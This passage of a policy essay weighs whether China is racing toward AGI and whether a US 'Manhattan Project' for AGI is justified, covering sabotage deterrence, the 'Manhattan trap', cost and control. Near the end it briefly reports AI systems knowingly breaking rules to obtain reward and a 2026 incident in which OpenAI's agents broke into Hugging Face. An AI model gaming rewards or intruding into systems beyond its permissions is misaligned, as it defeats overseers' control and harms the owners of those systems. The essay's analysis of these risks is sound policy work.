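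Sheehan did not rule out a secret project "somewhere deep in a bunker in Western China". Xu thought that American intelligence or Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would notice if anyone smuggled in enough chips for it. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2025, because China could use more of its own chips, for which Nvidia has no sales records. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and another Chinese company, Cambricon, planned to make 500,000. The Five-Year Plan also proposes to explore "ultra-large" computing clusters, which would make a concentrated effort easier but would serve commercial AI just as well.

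A more interesting objection is that China might be trying to reach AGI by a cheaper route. According to American Affairs, some Chinese researchers think that larger language models won't lead to AGI, and that machines will have to learn from the physical world through robots and self-driving cars. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes such work in the city as part of "China's march to general AI". On this view, a factory full of robots might be an AGI project that a comparison of data centers would miss.

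This is a gap in the skeptics' case, but it gives Helberg's claim little support, because a country that only wanted better robots would build the same factory. American Affairs also reports that a different view, that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, is perhaps the most influential in China.

China's only program that resembles a national mobilization is for chips. Chan called the effort to build a domestic semiconductor supply chain "Manhattan Project-like", and the Five-Year Plan promises "extraordinary measures" to get around American export controls. China would need those chips for an AGI project, but also for phones, cars and missiles.

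### Whether China's leaders are in a hurry

Chinese leaders talk about AI as a competition. In 2018, Xi called AI a way to take the initiative in global science and technology. The economist Martin Chorzempa, writing for DigiChina, found 52 mentions of AI in the new Five-Year Plan, up from six in the previous one. He also found talk of "fierce international competition" and military metaphors about storming fortified positions. In Brookings' June 2026 podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?*, the former White House official R. David Edelman said that the idea of a race was "more baked into the dynamic in China" than in the United States.

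That is a stronger statement about racing than most skeptics would accept, and it deserves some weight. But Edelman was talking about AI in general rather than AGI. When asked about aims, he said that the American laboratories were "chasing the prize" and that the Chinese government and laboratories were "chasing the application". Chan, on the same podcast, described the Chinese as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they believe AI will transform the economy but do not plan around the arrival of a machine that can do everything.

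The Chinese government's behavior mostly suggests that it is not in a desperate race toward AGI. In 2023 Baidu had to wait months for a license before offering its chatbot to the public, a requirement that a government in such a race would probably have waived. In early 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition", but he had diplomatic reasons to say so, and the remark alone proves little.

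Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download and run them. This is harder to explain away. If Beijing believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage, it would be strange to let its companies share their progress with Americans. This may be changing. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of a conference in Shanghai, says that Chinese laboratory leaders had felt no government pressure to close their models, but mentions public reports that Beijing was considering limits on exporting the most advanced ones. Such limits would be some evidence that Beijing had changed its mind, but it might also impose them to protect its companies or to keep hacking tools at home.

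### Why a narrow gap doesn't settle it

Chinese models are now close behind American ones, but that alone doesn't show that China is racing toward AGI. In April 2026 Chan put the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind the American frontier. Edelman said on the Brookings podcast that the American lead depended on whom you asked, and gave three, six and 18 months as possible answers.

A company selling coding assistants wants nearly the same model as a company trying to build AGI. Both want it to reason well, write software and work for hours without help. A small gap therefore shows that Chinese companies are good at making such models, but not why they make them. Yang's statement that only AGI is worth working on is better evidence of Moonshot's motive.

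Distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, partly explains the narrow gap. Chan testified that Anthropic had reported large distillation campaigns by several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had documented similar ones. He did not think these campaigns fully explained China's progress, because distillation can improve a model only so far and Chinese laboratories had published innovations of their own.

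The more China's progress depends on distillation, the less it supports Helberg's claim. Copying a stronger model can keep a company close behind the leader, but it requires someone else to be ahead. If Chinese companies owe their position mainly to distillation, they would need another method to reach AGI first. They might be able to take the lead if they owe it mainly to their own research, but that still wouldn't show that the state had decided to try.

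### The verdicts

| Claim | On the evidence of November 2024 | On the evidence of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies say they aim at AGI | True of DeepSeek, and probably of a few others | True of several leading companies, including Alibaba, but not of the whole industry |
| The state has made AGI a goal | Partly supported, by one Politburo sentence, local plans and a state-backed institute | Probably true, as a long-term research goal with no date |
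| China is committing resources on the needed scale | Unsupported | Unsupported for AGI, though true for chips |
| Leaders act as if being first were urgent and decisive | Unsupported | Urgency is well supported for AI in general, but not for AGI |

Helberg was therefore not justified in saying that China was racing toward AGI, and two more years of evidence have not shown that he was right. In November 2024 he could have defended the weaker claim that some Chinese companies were trying to build AGI and that the government had begun to encourage research on it, and the evidence for that claim has grown since.

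## Whether a Chinese race would justify the program

Even if Helberg was right that China is racing toward AGI, that alone would not justify an American Manhattan Project. Coming second would also have to do lasting harm, and the program would have to make the United States noticeably more likely to come first, without creating dangers worse than the one it removes. Helberg said little about these conditions. Kuiken said more, and his argument may not depend on China racing.

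### Whether being first would last

At a hearing in November 2024, Kuiken called it "critical" to reach AGI before anyone else. He said the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China got there first, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. This is a much stronger claim than Helberg's, because "perpetual" means that the loser never catches up. Helberg had claimed only that countries quick to exploit new technology can "often" shift the balance of power.

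Kuiken's reported remarks don't explain why the disadvantage would be permanent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a fuller case that June in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, where he argued that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage". The usual explanation is that AI will take over improving AI, so progress will speed up and a small lead will become enormous. If AI ability could be measured on a single scale and doubled every six months, a country six months ahead would have AI twice as good as its rival's. If ability doubled every month, the same lead would make its AI 64 times as good.

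Even then, the rival will reach the same point six months later unless the leader stops it. The disadvantage would be perpetual only if the rapid progress never leveled off, or if the leader used its advantage to disable the rival's AI. The original Manhattan Project gave the United States a monopoly on the atomic bomb for just four years, and Soviet spies helped end that monopoly.

In August 2026 CNAS concluded that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A country would have to use AGI to gain wealth, power or influence, so AGI would have to do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. This might not always work. For example, if an AGI designed a better missile, the country would still need factories to build it. CNAS also warned that AGI might arrive so gradually that no country would clearly be first. One of its nine recommendations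 is that Washington prepare to copy or steal AGI if China builds it first, which would be pointless if coming second were a perpetual disadvantage.

Weisiger (2025) similarly argued in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that AGI would probably bring military advantages but that these are easy to overstate. Even so, CNAS thought AGI might bring faster growth and new weapons.

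CNAS and Aschenbrenner may both be right, because CNAS was discussing AI that is about as good as humans at many tasks, while Aschenbrenner was discussing superintelligence. Kuiken's claim is much more plausible for superintelligence. The Commission's definition conflates the two, which makes it hard to see how much Kuiken's argument depends on the difference.

### If China is not racing

Kuiken's argument starts with "if the Chinese government were to get there first", so he doesn't have to show that China is trying hard. A Chinese company might get there first through a lucky discovery, and a country might reasonably pay to insure against that.

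The program's value as insurance depends on how much it reduces China's chance of building AGI first. If American companies are likely to win without the program, that chance is already small, and the program can't reduce it much. China's chance would be even smaller if it were not racing.

The program might also speed up China's work along with America's. According to The Washington Times, the company Gladstone AI reported in April 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories. The company based this on interviews with laboratory staff, intelligence officers and others. If it is right, China will get some of what the United States pays to discover, and the government should fund better security before it funds faster research.

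Better security and government testing of powerful models would be worth having whether or not China is racing. There is therefore a good case for a large federal AI program without Helberg's premise, but that program would differ from one for "racing to and acquiring" AGI.

### Whether the program would start the race

Chinese leaders have so far treated AGI mostly as a long-term research goal. If the United States, which has the best AI companies, publicly launched a Manhattan Project for AGI, Beijing might decide that AGI deserves a Chinese crash program too.

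Lovely compared the Commission's proposal with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when Defense Department officials and hawkish politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. He wrote that the claim helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a huge military buildup before new intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens.

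This is mostly right. The intelligence estimate of September 1961 gave the Soviets 10 to 25 launchers, and the figure of four came later, but the gap was certainly in America's favor. Lovely could have made more of what happened next. Kennedy kept building missiles after he learned this, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. In 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, put missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for his weakness in long-range ones. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had caught up. It had its own reasons to want missiles, so we can't blame its whole buildup on the Americans, but the false alarm helped produce something like the threat Americans had feared.

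The comparison is weaker as a guide to China's intentions. Nobody doubted that the Soviets were building long-range missiles, since they had tested one in 1957 and Khrushchev boasted about them. The dispute was about how many they had, which satellites could settle by photographing the launch sites. A photograph of a data center doesn't show whether its owner is trying to build AGI or ordinary commercial software. The evidence in 1961 also contradicted the fears about Soviet missile numbers, whereas Helberg's claim in 2024 only lacked support.

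Kuiken thinks the worry about provoking an arms race is misplaced. In May 2025 he said at CNAS that "there basically is one going on right now in the AI space" and that America should be "pouring resources" into it. He was right that the two countries were competing hard in AI, and the competition has since grown. In November 2026 a bulletin from the Commission reported that China had proposed rules to restrict exports of its most advanced models. But hardly anyone disputes that the countries are competing in AI, and this evidence doesn't show that they are racing for AGI. Even if a race is under way, provocation can still make it worse. Washington's export controls on chips, for example, helped turn China's semiconductor policy into the closest thing the country has to a Manhattan Project.

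The critics' prediction remains untested because there has been no American program for China to respond to. China has not visibly responded to the Commission's proposal with a crash program of its own. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, concluded that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" and that Washington should avoid provoking it.

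The advice against a Manhattan Project for AGI depends on Helberg being wrong about China. If China is already racing, an American program can't start the race, though it might still make the race faster and more dangerous.

### Sabotage

China might also respond by attacking the program. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) criticized the Commission's proposal by name in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI. Schmidt and Wang criticized the proposal even though both had urged Washington to compete harder with China.

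They argue that a country whose rival is approaching superintelligence has a strong reason to disable the rival's project before it succeeds. The rival may lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and use it to dominate other countries. Either outcome would threaten the first country's survival.

A rival state could begin by spying, then quietly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly attack the computers that run the cooling and power, and eventually attack the buildings. Burying a data center to protect it could make construction take three to five times as long. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists.

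Hendrycks and colleagues imagine the program as a government compound in the desert, built to win a "strategic monopoly". The Commission didn't ask for a compound, and Kuiken wanted contracts with companies. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that corporations are already paying for several "AI Manhattan Projects". If Beijing can tolerate those projects, a federal contract with the same companies might not provoke an attack.

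Kuiken can't rely on this defense, though, if he also believes that Chinese AGI would put the United States at a perpetual disadvantage. American AGI would then do the same to China, and Beijing would have the same reason not to wait. CNAS recommends that Washington hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and Chinese planners could presumably hold a similar exercise about the United States.

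Rendall and colleagues are less sure that an attack would come. Governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power over what look like harmless computers. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that leaders might take a similar risk if they saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

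This danger is greater if Helberg's premise is true. Chinese leaders would have little reason to bomb a data center in Texas if they saw AI as a way to improve factories, but much more if they were racing because they thought AGI would decide the balance of power.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, turn this into a general argument that racing is self-defeating. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. These assumptions make racing attractive, but they also imply that rivals will see the project as a threat to their existence and that losing control of the system would be catastrophic. Even if the system stayed under control, whoever ran it would have enormous power over other Americans.

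A racing country could avoid war if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would have no reason to race them. It could try to hide the project, but the project would need too much power, equipment and staff to stay secret. Its rivals might also hold off from attacking because they expected to win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to slow down for safety. China could erase the United States' lead by stealing the research, and would have more reason to attack if it couldn't.

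This argument is good against racing to superintelligence but weaker against racing to AGI. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge this, since a country might benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, where others could keep up. A defender of the program could therefore answer the argument by saying that AGI would be useful but not decisive, but would then have to give up the claim of a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" and most of the case for urgency.

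The trap also depends on what China is doing. Katzke and Futerman compare the situation to a "trust dilemma", in which both countries prefer mutual restraint but neither wants to be the only one holding back. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets 0.

Let *p* be the probability that China holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* to the United States on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. So the United States should hold back if *p* is more than one in nine. But if China is certain to race, *p* is zero, and the United States gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back.

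In this model, Helberg's premise would support racing. The numbers are only illustrative, and if a two-sided race were likely enough to end in human extinction, holding back could be better even against a rival that raced. But the example shows why it matters whether he was right, since a false report that China is certain to race could make both countries race when both would rather not.

The way out is for each country to promise restraint and let the other check. Katzke and Futerman think that inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI. Telling them apart would probably be harder than that, because companies that sell coding assistants want much the same models as companies that want AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary pause would last without a way to verify it, and Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would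 be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose any such agreement. Talks are at least possible, since Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for more.

### Who would control it

When Axios asked Kuiken about losing control of AGI, he replied that he would take American democracy over the Chinese government. His answer doesn't address the possibility that nobody would control the system.

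The original Manhattan Project faced a similar question, because some of its scientists feared the first bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. According to Hendrycks and his co-authors, Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead because the calculated risk was lower. Kuiken named no such limit, and the recommendation doesn't call for one.

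Axios also asked whether a race to AGI called for more regulation. Schriver said he didn't think the administration was "completely allergic" to regulation of AI, and that he would be more concerned if Americans were "asleep at the switch as China surged ahead". His view of the administration has partly held up. In June 2026, Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* reported that Trump had signed an order asking companies to let the government review new models before release. The reviews are voluntary, so a company racing to release a model could skip them.

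Neither commissioner said who would decide that a system was too dangerous to develop further, whether the program would stop if China seemed to be catching up, or who in the United States would command an AGI the government had acquired. These questions have become more pressing. Rendall and colleagues describe AI systems that knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, and cite investigations of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

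### What $10 billion to $30 billion would buy

Kuiken's estimate of $10 billion to $30 billion over several years is small beside what companies are already spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest $650 billion in 2026, a rate that would cover Kuiken's lower figure in about six days and his higher one in about 17. Not all of that is for AI, and Kuiken made his estimate in May 2025, before spending had grown so much. Even so, $30 billion over five years would be $6 billion a year, less than 1% of what the four companies planned to invest in 2026.

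His higher figure is close to what the original Manhattan Project cost, adjusted for inflation. But the economy was much smaller then. Hendrycks and his co-authors put the project's cost at 0.4% of American GDP, and the same share today would be about $120 billion.

A small program could still matter if it paid for things companies neglect, such as protection from foreign spies. The DX rating might matter more than the money, at least for electrical transformers and other scarce equipment. The rating would help less with chips, because American AI companies are already the main buyers and would often be jumping ahead of each other in line.

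At Kuiken's price, the program would probably have little effect on who reaches AGI first. A program large enough to change the outcome would cost far more and give Beijing a stronger reason to respond.

It is also unclear what the government would get for its money. By August 2026 officials had the further option of taking shares in AI companies, which the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) discusses. Shares would at least give the public part of the profits, but they would not necessarily give the government control of an AGI.

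### Helberg in office

Helberg became under secretary of state for economic affairs in October 2025 and has since argued for leaving projects to private companies. In January 2026 he discussed Pax Silica, an American-led international agreement to secure the AI supply chain. "We don't believe in these various projects being government run", he said, because only private companies would run them efficiently (Hudson Institute, *Pax Silica*, 2026). In May he contrasted America's approach with one based on state-run megaprojects, according to GovInsider's *Greater collaboration required to realise the full potential of technology* (2026).

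This may not be a reversal, because the January projects were mines, factories and ports, and the May remark, which the reporter paraphrased, was about AI strategy in general. The Commission had also proposed contracts with private companies, which Helberg could support while opposing a government laboratory. But the comparison with the Manhattan Project, which the Army ran, is hard to reconcile with his new position.

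A different part of the January talk fits the recommendation less well. Helberg said that winning the AI race meant winning in innovation, market share and supply chains. He wanted other countries to use American AI, and said that "exquisite technology that no one uses" was no way to win. This is closer to CNAS's point that a country gains power by using AI than to the idea that whoever builds AGI first wins. He also said that "America started the AI race", presumably to boast about American inventiveness, but this is odd given that he had defended a crash program by saying that China was racing.

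### What became of the recommendation

In early 2025 Axios reported that Congress was busy with the budget and that work on specific legislation would "likely pick up". That December, Congress passed a defense act requiring the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI, including AGI. This shows some interest in AGI, but falls far short of a program to acquire it.

In November 2025 Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into an AI platform for research. He compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's in the order, but the mission's purpose is to speed up science with AI, not to build AGI before China does.

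The Commission itself no longer seems to be pressing for the program, at least in public. Its *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) marks ten of its 28 recommendations as the most important, and none of the nine published in full is for an AGI program. The other is in a classified annex and concerns "advanced technology competition" with China, so it could be about AGI.

The Commission also proposed a "Quantum First" goal for 2030, and argued for it more carefully than it had for AGI. It "presumes" that China is racing to build quantum computers that can break codes, and says openly that it is assuming this for the purposes of the recommendation. Readers can still ask for evidence of such a race. The Commission then explains that being first might matter because such a computer could defeat the encryption that much of the world relies on.

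In August 2026 Kuiken, by then the Commission's vice chair, told Reuters that a national data strategy was "our most important recommendation", according to a Chinese report, 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026). He was discussing a Commission paper on China's use of data, so he may have meant only the most important one on that subject.

The Commission published its next annual report on November 18, 2026, with 30 recommendations, ten of them marked as most important, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). The topics listed for the Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) include data and the "AI tech stack", the layers of technology from chips to applications. The list doesn't mention AGI, but it is short, so the report could still contain a recommendation about it.
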